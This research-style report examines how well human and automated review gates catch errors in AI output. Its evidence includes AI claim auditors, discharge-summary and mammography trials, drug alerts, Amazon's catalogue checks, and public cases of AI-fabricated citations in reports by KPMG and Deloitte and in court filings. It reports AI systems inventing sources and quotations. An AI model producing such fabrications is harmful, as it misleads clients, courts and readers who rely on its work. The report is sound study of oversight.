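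Over five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors, which the agents fixed. Not all were false claims, and the largest group concerned layout, such as figures printed pages away from the text about them. Three of the checks also raised eight false alarms. One of these checks treated a statement that a result was *not* significant as a claim that it was.

To test the AI auditors, Nguyen and Bagci changed five citations in a finished paper to the wrong sources and rewrote six claims to go beyond their evidence. The auditors flagged all eleven errors in each of three repetitions. Among the unaltered sentences, they wrongly flagged two claims and no citations. With only eleven errors, the true catch rate could be as low as about 72%, even if the errors were independent.

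The finished papers contained a different kind of error, claims that were slightly too broad. One ScientistCrew paper, for example, stated that mislabelled data harms "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one, logistic regression. Two people audited five papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single AI agent without the checks. They found overly broad claims more often than wrong numbers. Of 618 numbers, one was wrong, in a paper by the single agent. On the two tasks that both systems had done, each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although ScientistCrew had generated about ninety times as much text in the process.

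The claim auditor had approved the sentence about linear classifiers because it checked each sentence against a list of supported claims. The list contained a sound claim about logistic regression, and the auditor accepted the broader wording as a version of it. Without the list, the same auditor flagged the sentence. A purchasing system could fail in the same way. If its extracted facts include "supplier B: £80 a chair", an auditor that reads only those facts will approve a recommendation based on £80, even though the price list restricts that price to orders of 5,000 or more.

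Nguyen and Bagci then added a list of what each study had *not* tested.

| Check for overreach | Overreaching sentences flagged, out of 5 | Acceptable sentences flagged, out of 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 | 24 |
| Auditor with a list of untested cases | 4 | 21 |
| Code alone, using the same list | 2 | 12 |

The improvement amounts to one sentence, and the researchers wrote the new rules after seeing the errors, so it needs a fresh test. The false alarms matter more for a review gate, because a reviewer who has dismissed many of them may well dismiss the next flag too. People had accepted the sentences behind 21 of the improved auditor's 25 flags. A separate automatic checker for numbers did worse, flagging 47 of 528 correct numbers along with the one real error, even after the researchers improved it.

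### Judging work that has no answer key

A recommendation also involves judgements that code can't settle, such as whether faster delivery from supplier A justifies a higher price. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI can make such judgements about research. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

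Other researchers gave the same proposal the higher score an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, favoured it 60% of the time, and almost all the others' results were consistent with guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

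The researchers' preferences don't establish which proposals would have worked. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time when all their judgements were counted, not just the confident ones. The benchmark therefore shows that AI judges can't yet stand in for these experts, but not that the AI judges' choices are wrong.

Two of the models' faults would matter in a purchasing check. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, so an automatic check should at least compare them in both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions told them not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about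 4 of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but it is the relevant one here because competing recommendations for the same purchase also answer the same question. An AI judge might favour the page that most closely addresses the request for cheap chairs, even if another supplier is the better choice.

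A model may also be a poor judge of its own work. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents proposed inexpensive experiments and then chose among their own proposals. They were worse at choosing than at proposing. If the model that wrote the case for supplier B also checks it, its approval is weak evidence that the case is sound.

High scores on general tests don't guarantee good open-ended work either. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme in October. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities,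 so a high benchmark score is a poor reason to let a recommendation skip review.

### Triggers for human review

These results suggest six conditions under which software should send a recommendation to a person, even if it sounds confident. The last column applies each condition to the £80 price.

| Trigger | Measured support | Would it flag the £80 price? |
|---|---|---|
| A quoted source can't be found | Good for this narrow fault. About 7% of the passages cited in Ahuja's summaries were not in the filing | No, because the price is in B's price list |
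| A claim is absent from the inputs | Promising but small. AI auditors flagged all 6 planted overclaims and 4 of 5 natural ones | Only if the checker reads the minimum order beside the price |
| Different models disagree | Partial. Pooling systems raised the errors found from 71 to 93, with false alarms uncounted | Only if one of the models notices the minimum order |
| A required item is missing | Good for people with marked omissions, who found 54% instead of 17% at Accenture. Automatic marking is untested | Yes, if the list asks for the minimum order |
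| The action is costly or irreversible | None as a way of finding errors. The case for it is arithmetic | Yes, if the order is above the limit |
| Confidence is high but the evidence is thin | Indirect. Confidence alone was a weak guide, and all 16 errors in Lijo's test came from reviews that never opened the relevant line | Only if the system never checked B's price list for the conditions |

Software can easily search a source for a quotation, but it can wrongly report that a genuine one is missing. Ahuja found that 20% of apparent citation failures came from converting the documents to another format, and Nguyen and Bagci's code rejected genuine quotations because of hyphens at line breaks. The software should compare the quotation with the original file and ignore formatting differences such as these hyphens. It will still pass a genuine quotation that doesn't support the claim.

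Checking for claims that don't appear in the inputs targets the kind of made-up claims that guardrails reduced in the hiring pipeline. The checker should use the suppliers' documents rather than another model's summary of them, or it may approve claims that repeat the summary's errors.

For the disagreement trigger, each model should work out the supplier's price from the documents before it sees the others' answers. The models should come from different companies, since rerunning one model added nothing in Litvak's test. Even then, agreement is much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. One of Ahuja's answer keys wrongly treated a client as meeting legal size thresholds when its figures were just below them, which is like applying a discount to an order too small to qualify. Two models were right and lost marks for it, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same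 mistake as the key. The study passed all its automatic checks, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating an implausible result.

Sending every expensive order to a person doesn't ensure that they will examine it more closely. Junior clinicians didn't find more fabricated statements when the stakes were described as higher. The reviewer therefore also needs a specific task, such as finding the price for 2,000 chairs in the price list.

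"Thin evidence" needs a definition that code can apply. A company might flag any recommendation with a stated confidence above 90% if one of the prices behind the ranking has no source passage, or if the system never opened the page with the conditions for that price. No experiment has tested this combination. The rule would at least keep recommendations from skipping review on the basis of high confidence alone.

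The false alarms from several triggers add up. If each of the six wrongly flags 5% of sound recommendations, independently of the others, about 26% of sound recommendations will reach a person. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are flawed and the triggers together flag 40 of them. The reviewer would see about 290 cases instead of 1,000, and one in seven would be flawed, compared with one in 20 overall. The other ten flawed recommendations would go through unreviewed. The company would learn about those only by checking a random sample of the cases that set off no trigger, and the same sample would show which triggers catch enough errors to justify their false alarms.

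## Review gates observed in hospitals and companies

Outside of experiments, the number of errors that reviewers miss is usually unknown. A few hospital studies addressed this by comparing signed documents with patients' records, or by waiting until missed errors were discovered. Companies report on themselves and mostly publish what is easy to count, such as edits, approvals and complaints.

### Discharge documents for children

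In October 2026, researchers posted a preprint on medRxiv of a trial in which an AI model drafted discharge documents for children leaving an emergency department, and clinicians edited the drafts before signing them. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to AI drafting or to the department's usual templates, and analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. The model made the errors in its drafts without the researchers planting any.

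| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected before signing | Catch rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that the patient's record did not support | 22 | 18 | 82% | 60% to 95% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% | 11% to 50% |

The margins assume the errors were independent, so they are a little too narrow if several errors came from the same draft. Even so, a gap this large between the two rows is unlikely to be due to chance.

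A clinician who has just seen the patient can usually tell when the record describes something that never happened, as with the invented splint in the Korean study. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it is usually a real medical term in a plausible place. "BS", for example, can mean breath sounds or bowel sounds, and "bowel sounds normal" would look unremarkable in the record of a child with a cough. A high catch rate for inventions is therefore weak evidence that reviewers also catch small changes of meaning.

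A midpoint review would be a good place to check how the model expands abbreviations. The software could list each abbreviation with its expansion and source sentence, and a clinician could check the list faster than they could read the document. A hospital could also instruct the model not to expand abbreviations in documents meant for other doctors. Yesil reports no test of either remedy.

None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. With only 58 AI-drafted records, however, the true rate for such records could still be about 5%. Families understood the AI-drafted information about as well as the usual kind. The trial took place in a single department and did not follow the children's health afterwards.

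### What an edit count leaves out

The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%) but corrected only 24 of the 44 errors (55%), so the edit rate alone could mislead a manager into thinking the gate was working well. Even if each correction was in a different draft, the clinicians edited at least 24 drafts without correcting either kind of error, changing something else, such as the wording. Doctors in the simulated patient-message study also edited drafts without fixing the flaw.

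The edit rate would be 83% whether the clinicians had corrected all 44 errors or none of them. It would fall if the AI got better, even if the reviewers were just as careful. Counting changed words doesn't help either, because it gives most weight to the errors that clinicians already catch. Deleting an invented sentence might remove a dozen words, while correcting an abbreviation changes one or two.

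Yesil recommends using auditing software to compare the AI's raw drafts with the signed records. This comparison shows what people changed, but any error they missed appears in both versions, so an auditor also needs the patient's notes to find it.

The 58 drafts contained 44 errors of these two kinds, so a hospital with similar drafts would need to audit about 130 to find 100 errors, enough to estimate the overall catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. A purchasing department with one error in every 20 recommendations would need to audit about 2,000 to find as many, so it has good reason to plant some errors deliberately.

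### Drafts written overnight

A ten-week pilot with hospital doctors shows two other ways routine figures can mislead. According to Epocrates, a tool called MedAgentBrief wrote discharge summaries overnight and emailed them to the doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. The tool linked each statement to its source note and checked its own draft for made-up content before sending it. Only 2% of the content was made up, and nobody reported a citation error.

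A count of zero could mean that the citations were all correct or that few doctors opened them. The report of missing information is more useful because it shows where the gaps came from. Some information was not in the clinical notes, and the model left out some details because it did not identify them as important. Some events happened after the tool wrote the draft.

A better model would not have fixed that last kind of omission. A doctor who was on the ward that morning can fill the gap if they ask what has changed since the draft. A purchasing system has the same problem if it extracts prices on Monday and a supplier issues a new price list on Wednesday. A final reviewer should therefore see when the system read each source.

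Doctors also overestimated how much time the tool saved. According to TechTarget, more than 65% of them thought it saved time, and nearly a third thought it saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving was under three minutes and was not statistically significant. The survey covered only about ten doctors, and some of them valued the reduced mental effort more than the time saved. But a company that plans staffing around reviewers' own estimates of how long a check takes could be wrong by a wide margin.

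### Mammograms with one reader or two

Breast cancer screening provides much stronger evidence, because many missed cancers eventually come to light. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. A trial called MASAI randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI's risk score decided how many radiologists were needed. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the steps:

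1. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. The software's settings were meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination went to ordinary double reading.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but read the images before switching on marks that showed where the AI had found something suspicious. The AI provided these marks only for scores of 8 or more.
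4. The radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Difficult cases could go to a meeting of two radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports outcomes over the following two years. The table combines both sets of results.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
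|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that surfaced later (calculated from the published rates) | about 82 | about 93 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The catch rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found then or later, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI-supported group. With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The 44% refers to readings, not minutes, so the time saved could be somewhat larger or smaller.

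AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer surfaced afterwards, and that smaller difference could be due to chance. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra 76 would probably not have surfaced within two years if the radiologists had missed them. Similar cancers that went undetected in the other group aren't counted as misses, so the 73.8% for ordinary double reading may be too high.

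Finding a cancer years early is valuable only if it would eventually have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and that the least aggressive kind of early-stage growth did not increase. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

A catch rate also depends on how long researchers wait for misses to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed British women for 39 months and put the first radiologist's catch rate at 43.7%, against 54.1% for Google's AI. The longer wait probably explains part of the difference from the Swedish figures, although a single reader would also miss more cancers than two readers. A company auditing its purchases must also choose how long to wait. A wrong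 chair price shows up on the first invoice, but a bad warranty term may not matter until a chair breaks three years later.

### Why routing suited mammography

The radiologists only had to decide whether to recall each woman. They worked from the mammogram itself, and the AI added a number and some marks but no written argument. Biopsies confirmed the cancers they found, and follow-up revealed others they had missed, so researchers could measure both the detection rate and the false alarms. Eleven of the sixteen radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so that the best readers wouldn't all end up on one side of the comparison.

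The radiologists were told to recall women whose AI risk scores were in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. The false alarm rate would have been much higher if they had simply followed the AI.

These results are more favourable to combining people with AI than those of the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the AI's estimates did not improve radiologists' average accuracy. One possible reason is that the Swedish readers saw the exact spot that had raised suspicion and could check it immediately. Another is that they saw the marks only after looking for themselves. But the two studies covered different diseases and used different AI systems, and MASAI changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the marks contributed.

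Hernström and colleagues hoped the score itself would influence radiologists, with a low score leading them to raise fewer false alarms and a high score leading them to miss fewer cancers. This makes use of the effect of rarity, since readers become more alert where cancer is more common. The danger is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who expects to find nothing.

AI-supported reading found more cancers overall than double reading, but it found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 versus 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. That shortfall could easily be due to chance, but a company that routed its recommendations would still want to check each important type of case separately.

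Every woman in MASAI had at least one radiologist look at her images. The trial therefore supports giving low-risk cases one human reader instead of two, but not the policy in the decision models, which let cases through with no human reader when the AI's confidence is high.

Routing also needs adjustment when it moves to a new place. In the British study, researchers ran Google's system at 12 screening sites without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibrating. Even in Sweden, only 7.2% of examinations got the top score, rather than the intended 10%, which meant about 1,500 fewer second readings.

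A supplier recommendation lacks most of these advantages. Several suppliers may be acceptable, the buyer may never learn how the rejected ones would have performed, and few companies make 100,000 comparable purchases. A company could still copy parts of the procedure by asking for a second reviewer only on risky orders, showing the source before the AI's conclusion, and defaulting to full review whenever the score is missing.

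### Drug alerts and the 100% that nobody chose

Some gates work in reverse, with software checking a person's decision and the person judging whether the warning is right. In *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) studied alerts about dangerous drug combinations at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In 2015 the hospital replaced its own records system with a commercial one. TinyFish cites the result as a warning about excessive alerts, but the paper supports a different explanation.

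| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting alerts per 100 drug orders | about 2 | about 11 |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 8.4% |
| Medium alerts accepted | 29.3% | 7.5% |
| When the alert appeared | When the doctor chose the drug | When the doctor signed the orders |
| How to override it | Impossible for the most severe; a reason for each medium alert | One click for all alerts on the screen |

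Acceptance here means the doctor cancelled one of the two drugs. The rate was 100% under the old system because it blocked doctors from ordering the most dangerous combinations, so the figure did not reflect anyone's judgement. Most of the drop to 8.4% therefore comes from the hospital losing that block.

The medium alerts make a fairer comparison, since doctors could override them in both systems. A longer list of less important warnings could explain part of the drop in acceptance. But acceptance also fell for identical pairs of drugs, such as from 29.6% to 8.9% for citalopram (an antidepressant) combined with omeprazole (which reduces stomach acid).

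In March 2016 the hospital stopped showing the least severe alerts unless a doctor asked for them, which halved interruptions. Acceptance of medium alerts rose from 6.9% to 9.2%, and of the most severe from 9.1% to 12.7%. If volume had been the main problem, halving it should have restored much more of the lost acceptance. Doctors may have stopped trusting the alerts by then, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that fewer alerts might not restore lost trust.

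They think the workflow mattered more. Years earlier, when the old system began treating alerts differently according to severity, acceptance of medium-severity alerts rose from 10% to 29%. The new system showed all three levels in much the same way. It also waited until the doctor had finished the order and was ready to sign, when changing course meant redoing work. This is some real-world evidence for an early gate, but the hospital changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of timing.

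Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 very severe alerts at a large teaching hospital and found that prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. Two kinds of blood thinner prescribed together caused about half of the alerts, and many alerts were false because the software didn't account for details of the patient's condition. If the pharmacists were right, prescribers had good reason to dismiss most of these warnings.

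Wright and colleagues did not judge whether individual overrides were sound, so their acceptance rates aren't catch rates either. Some of the overrides in Boston are still hard to defend. An expert panel had decided that doctors should never prescribe the drug pairs in the most severe group. After the change, doctors cancelled an order in response to only 8 of 37 alerts about one such pair, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and the muscle relaxant tizanidine.

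A block makes sense for the few errors that nobody has a good reason to make. The purchasing software could block an order until someone entered the minimum quantity for the quoted price, and keep blocking it if the order was below that minimum. This would stop the £80 error without relying on the reviewer to notice it. A block would be a poor way to handle a question of judgement, such as whether faster delivery is worth £2 a chair.

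### Amazon's product listings

Amazon receives millions of product submissions a day, far too many for people to read. It says its catalogue team uses several small AI models, some to extract facts such as dimensions and materials, and others instructed to criticise the results. If the models agree, the system stores the answer. Otherwise, a more capable model investigates, and may look at customer reviews, reasons for returns and the seller's history.

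The stronger model then writes a general lesson, which the system adds to the small models' instructions for similar products. In one case, the models disagreed about how customers would use a product, and the lesson was that certain technical terms couldn't settle the question without the pictures. People can correct these lessons, and the published design also has a queue for human review. Amazon argues that auditing the lessons is more practical than reading a sample of millions of outputs.

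Models can agree on a wrong answer, and the shared lessons could make this more likely, since a wrong lesson would lead all of them to the same mistake. Amazon recommends a falling rate of disagreement as the main sign that the system is learning, but the rate would also fall if the models all followed a wrong lesson. An audit of the lessons might reveal a bad rule, but not an error that never caused a disagreement and so never produced a lesson. To find those errors, somebody still has to check a random sample of the accepted answers against the products.

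Amazon also uses later complaints as evidence. Sellers correct listings or appeal, and customers return goods or leave bad reviews. A buyer will probably return a desk that is 10 centimetres too wide for the room, so a wrong width has a good chance of being discovered. A wrong description of the wood may never be discovered, and a listing that wrongly puts customers off produces no returns. Amazon says error rates fell continuously but doesn't publish them, and the article promotes Amazon's own AI service, Bedrock.

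Accounts of Amazon's systems differ on how much people contribute. Amazon's *Going beyond AI assistants* calls human feedback central to another system, which writes listings for sellers. One model writes the listing and a second validates it, Amazon's experts evaluate early output, and the seller accepts or edits the result. eisenhauerio's *Catalog AI*, a teaching notebook based on a *Harvard Business Review* article, says that when Amazon began automating improvements to its listings, most of the early output was unreliable, and the company relied on automatic filters and live experiments with shoppers rather than human review. Both accounts may be right, because a seller creating one listing can read it, but nobody can read millions of automatic changes.

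Sellers seem to change little when they are the final reviewers. When Amazon launched its AI listing tool in 2023, Search Engine Land reported that most sellers were using the generated text without edits. As in the emergency department, we can't tell from the edit rate whether the text was good or the reviewers didn't check it. But sellers know their own products, so they are better placed than an Amazon employee to notice when a listing names the wrong material.

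Live experiments measure whether a new title increases sales, and a title that exaggerates a product's qualities might do that very well. Returns would expose some of the exaggeration, but only after customers had paid. A company that tests AI-written text this way still needs a separate review gate to check whether the text is true.

The published figures for Amazon's automatic checks have a similar gap. Amazon Science's *Using LLMs to improve Amazon product listings* says that one process saves thousands of hours of human review, which measures labor saved rather than errors caught. *LLMs for customized marketing content generation and evaluation at scale* reports that an automatic checker for AI-written advertisements agreed with human reviewers 89.57% of the time. That figure means little without the share of bad advertisements the checker caught, because if reviewers rejected one advertisement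 in ten, a checker that approved everything would agree with them 90% of the time.

### Approvals that depend on the risk

In a tiered approval system, the level of review depends on how much harm an action could do. In April 2026, Amazon Web Services published an example of a healthcare agent with tiered approvals. The example shows how to build the gate, but not how carefully people will use it once they have hundreds of requests to approve. The old drug alert system in Boston was also tiered, and there are results from its use. It blocked the worst drug combinations, prompted doctors for a reason at the middle level, and showed only a passive note for the rest. Doctors took the middle-level alerts much more seriously before the hospital replaced the system.

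Amazon has begun requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval before they release code that AI wrote or helped to write, according to CoreProse, a software company's blog that retells press reports. Internal documents had reportedly listed such changes as a contributor to a rise in incidents. Amazon publicly described a meeting about the problem as normal business. These second-hand reports include no figures on whether senior engineers catch more defects.

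The rule may also create a queue. Suppose a team has 5 senior engineers who review the work of 15 others, each of whom submits four changes a day. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, each senior engineer spends four hours a day on reviews. If AI then doubles the number of changes, the senior engineers must either review for eight hours a day or cut each review to ten minutes. The approval rule and the signatures would look the same in either case.

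Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recommends a narrower version, with senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect critical matters such as revenue. If a quarter of the changes in the example were critical, the senior engineers would need only two hours a day to review them, even after the doubling. Automatic tests and less senior colleagues would check the rest. Somebody also has to decide which changes are critical, and even a small edit to a shared component can affect payments.

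The problem is especially acute at AI laboratories. According to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, its model Claude makes over 90% of the company's code contributions, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work. This isn't evidence that their reviews catch most defects. An engineer who didn't write a piece of code has to work out what it is supposed to do before judging whether it does it, and *Looks Fine to Me* found that running tests is often not enough.

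The usual records of code review need the same caution as edit counts. A 98% approval rate can result from excellent code or inattentive reviewers, and a short review may reflect carelessness or a trivial change. Defects found later are better evidence, but counting them too soon overstates the reviewers' catch rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are defective and reviewers stop 30 of them, a catch rate of 60%. If only half of the other 20 defects have surfaced after three months, the company will count 30 caught and 10 missed, and conclude that its reviewers catch 75%.

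Comparisons between AI-written and human-written code can also mislead. Engineers may give the AI the easier tasks, which would make its code look safer than it is. Defects per thousand lines will fall if the AI writes longer code to do the same job, so defects per completed task would be a fairer measure.

Software teams have an advantage over most offices because their tools normally keep every version of the code and record who approved each change and when. Each month, a company could take a random sample of approved changes, whether or not they caused an incident, give independent engineers enough time to examine them properly, and compare their findings with the original review. The independent engineers would miss some defects too, so their count of missed defects would still be a minimum, but it wouldn't be limited to problems that users reported.

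## Surveys, public failures and professional rules

### What people say about checking

Most companies don't seem to audit how their staff use AI. Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, found that 85% of the organisations in its research have a written AI policy, but only 32% monitor or audit the use of AI tools. Much of the evidence on everyday checking therefore comes from asking people about it.

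Two large surveys published in 2025 suggest that a lot of AI output goes unchecked. For *The State of AI*, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in mid-2024. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all of its output before using it, and a similar share said employees checked a fifth of it or less. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, University of Melbourne researchers, working with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

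McKinsey's respondents had to estimate what their colleagues do, and few of them can have measured it. The Melbourne figure doesn't separate people who skip the check once a month from people who never check. Neither figure shows what the checking consisted of. The doctors in the patient-message simulation could truthfully have said they reviewed every draft, but they missed two thirds of the flaws.

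People also skip approving the AI system itself. In *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, Gonzalez (2026) cites a report by the accounting firm EY in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. A company that does this may never have decided when people should review the AI's output.

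A survey of compliance teams, whose job is to keep a company within the law, suggests that failing to check AI output can lead to regulatory fines. Teams that skip these checks are nearly three times as likely to report a fine, according to Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*. Wright (2026) reported a month earlier, in *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*, that 40% of compliance teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. That figure may come from the same survey.

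The link with fines doesn't show that skipping checks causes them. Heavily regulated companies probably get more fines, and they have more rules to follow, which gives their staff more reason to skip checks. Suppose regulators fine 20% of heavily regulated companies and 4% of the rest, whether or not anyone checks the AI. If three quarters of the teams that skip checks work in heavily regulated companies, 16% of those teams will report a fine. If only a tenth of the teams that do check work in such companies, 5.6% of them will. Teams that skip checks would then be 2.9 times as likely to report a fine, even though checking had no effect. Some of the fines may also predate the use of AI, and some teams may have learned from an investigation that they had been skipping checks.

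The survey's sponsor may have had an interest in the result. Wright's article opens with figures from Enhesa, a company that tracks regulatory changes for clients. If Enhesa also ran the survey, the finding suits its business. *From legal complexity to clarity*, a presentation by one of its managers (Rolim, 2025), promotes compliance tools that combine AI with human experts.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

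Six months after the Melbourne survey appeared, KPMG International published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies around the world use AI agents to serve customers. Its dozens of short case studies had 45 references. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, found that only five of the 45 accurately identified a real source. Another 28 resembled real sources but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace.

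Many of the case studies were also wrong. One described the Austrian electricity company Verbund as using AI agents to manage its customers' energy. The nearest matching source was a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, which didn't mention agents. Another case study relied on a railway's press release from 2019, years before companies could buy such agents. In a third source, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the word "agents" referred to people.

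GPTZero separately judged whether each of the 33 traceable sources supported the claim it was cited for. Taken together, the two sets of verdicts show that the accuracy of a reference was little indication of whether the source supported the claim.

| Reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong title, author or date (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

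A reviewer who checked only whether the references were accurate would have approved all five case studies in the top row, including the two that failed, and objected to 11 in the bottom row whose claims were sound. Five is a very small number, and one of the two failures may be a misplaced footnote. GPTZero also acknowledges that KPMG may have meant some sources to support only part of a case study. But an accurate reference clearly did not guarantee that a case study was true.

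It isn't public who at KPMG reviewed the report before publication. GPTZero suspects that nobody checked the citations or the claims. KPMG also issued national versions with their own forewords and contact details, so staff in several countries had a chance to notice problems. The report stayed online for about eight months, during which trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated its claims.

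GPTZero found the errors with an automated search and published them on 12 June 2026. Four organisations then disputed KPMG's claims about them (The Next Web, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*). Transport for London called the claim that it used AI agents to coordinate the city's transport "misleading", and Swiss Federal Railways said the description of its journey planning was "not accurate", according to Business Today (2026).

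KPMG withdrew the report and opened an internal investigation. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that staff are expected to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources", according to the accounting news site Going Concern. So KPMG had a rule requiring the check that would have exposed the errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used, or how much of the report it wrote.

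A midpoint review of the case studies could have caught most of this if the reviewer had checked them against the press releases. Someone reading only the finished report would have seen a plausible account of a railway using AI. KPMG could also have emailed each case study to the company it described. The people who run London's transport network, for example, know whether AI agents coordinate it.

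### A refund, a health report and a court filing

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report that Deloitte had written for about US$290,000. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025). It had passed whatever checks Deloitte made, and the department had then accepted it. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the false references and alerted the media. Deloitte confirmed that some were wrong, supplied a corrected version and agreed to a partial refund.

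An outsider with the right expertise caught the invented quotation, which the author and the client had missed. It would have been easiest to catch when someone added it to the draft, because that person could have been required to attach the judgment being quoted. After that, it was one line in 237 pages, and a reader at the department had no particular reason to doubt it.

The department said that the corrections did not change the report's recommendations. The analysis may not have depended on the false references, or Deloitte may have replaced them without reconsidering the conclusions. The correction alone doesn't show which happened.

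Governments have made the same mistake in their own documents. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, lists five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or semi-official papers. One well-documented example is the *MAHA Report* on children's health, which a US presidential commission published in May 2025 with more than 500 references. Several cabinet members sat on the commission. Journalists at the news site NOTUS looked up the references and found seven that appeared not to exist. An epidemiologist listed as an author of one study said she hadn't written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version.

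The journalists also contacted researchers whose cited studies did exist. The report had cited one review as evidence about talking therapy for children, but a co-author said the review had not covered talking therapy. A midpoint reviewer with the paper open or a final reviewer who followed the reference could have found this, but checking only that the reference existed would not have revealed it.

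The best-known English case is *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), in which a barrister's written argument in a housing claim against a London council cited five cases that did not exist. The solicitors' side had the document before it went to court but did not catch the false citations. The council's lawyers could not find the cases and asked for copies. The barrister denied using AI tools, but the High Court concluded that she had either used them or deliberately included false citations. Looking up each case before relying on it would have taken a few minutes.

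The same judgment dealt with a second claim, in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. This reversed the usual arrangement, in which the client relies on the solicitor for legal research.

The judgment states that referral to the regulator is likely to be appropriate when a lawyer puts false citations before a court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, repeated the point in a warning notice in August. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026) states that blaming the AI would not be a suitable defence.

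### Which failures become public

The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal. Worldwide, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,000 court decisions involving material that AI had invented. Neither figure measures how often review fails. Many of the people in the database represented themselves, so no professional had reviewed their filings. The database total would also grow if enough new lawyers started using AI, even if lawyers became more careful. Neither figure includes false citations that solicitors caught before filing.

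Public cases also over-represent errors that a stranger can check. Anyone with a search engine can discover that a court judgment doesn't exist, and GPTZero can automatically search thousands of documents for false references. A wrong conclusion drawn from real sources is harder to discover, because someone has to read the sources, know the subject and care enough to argue about it.

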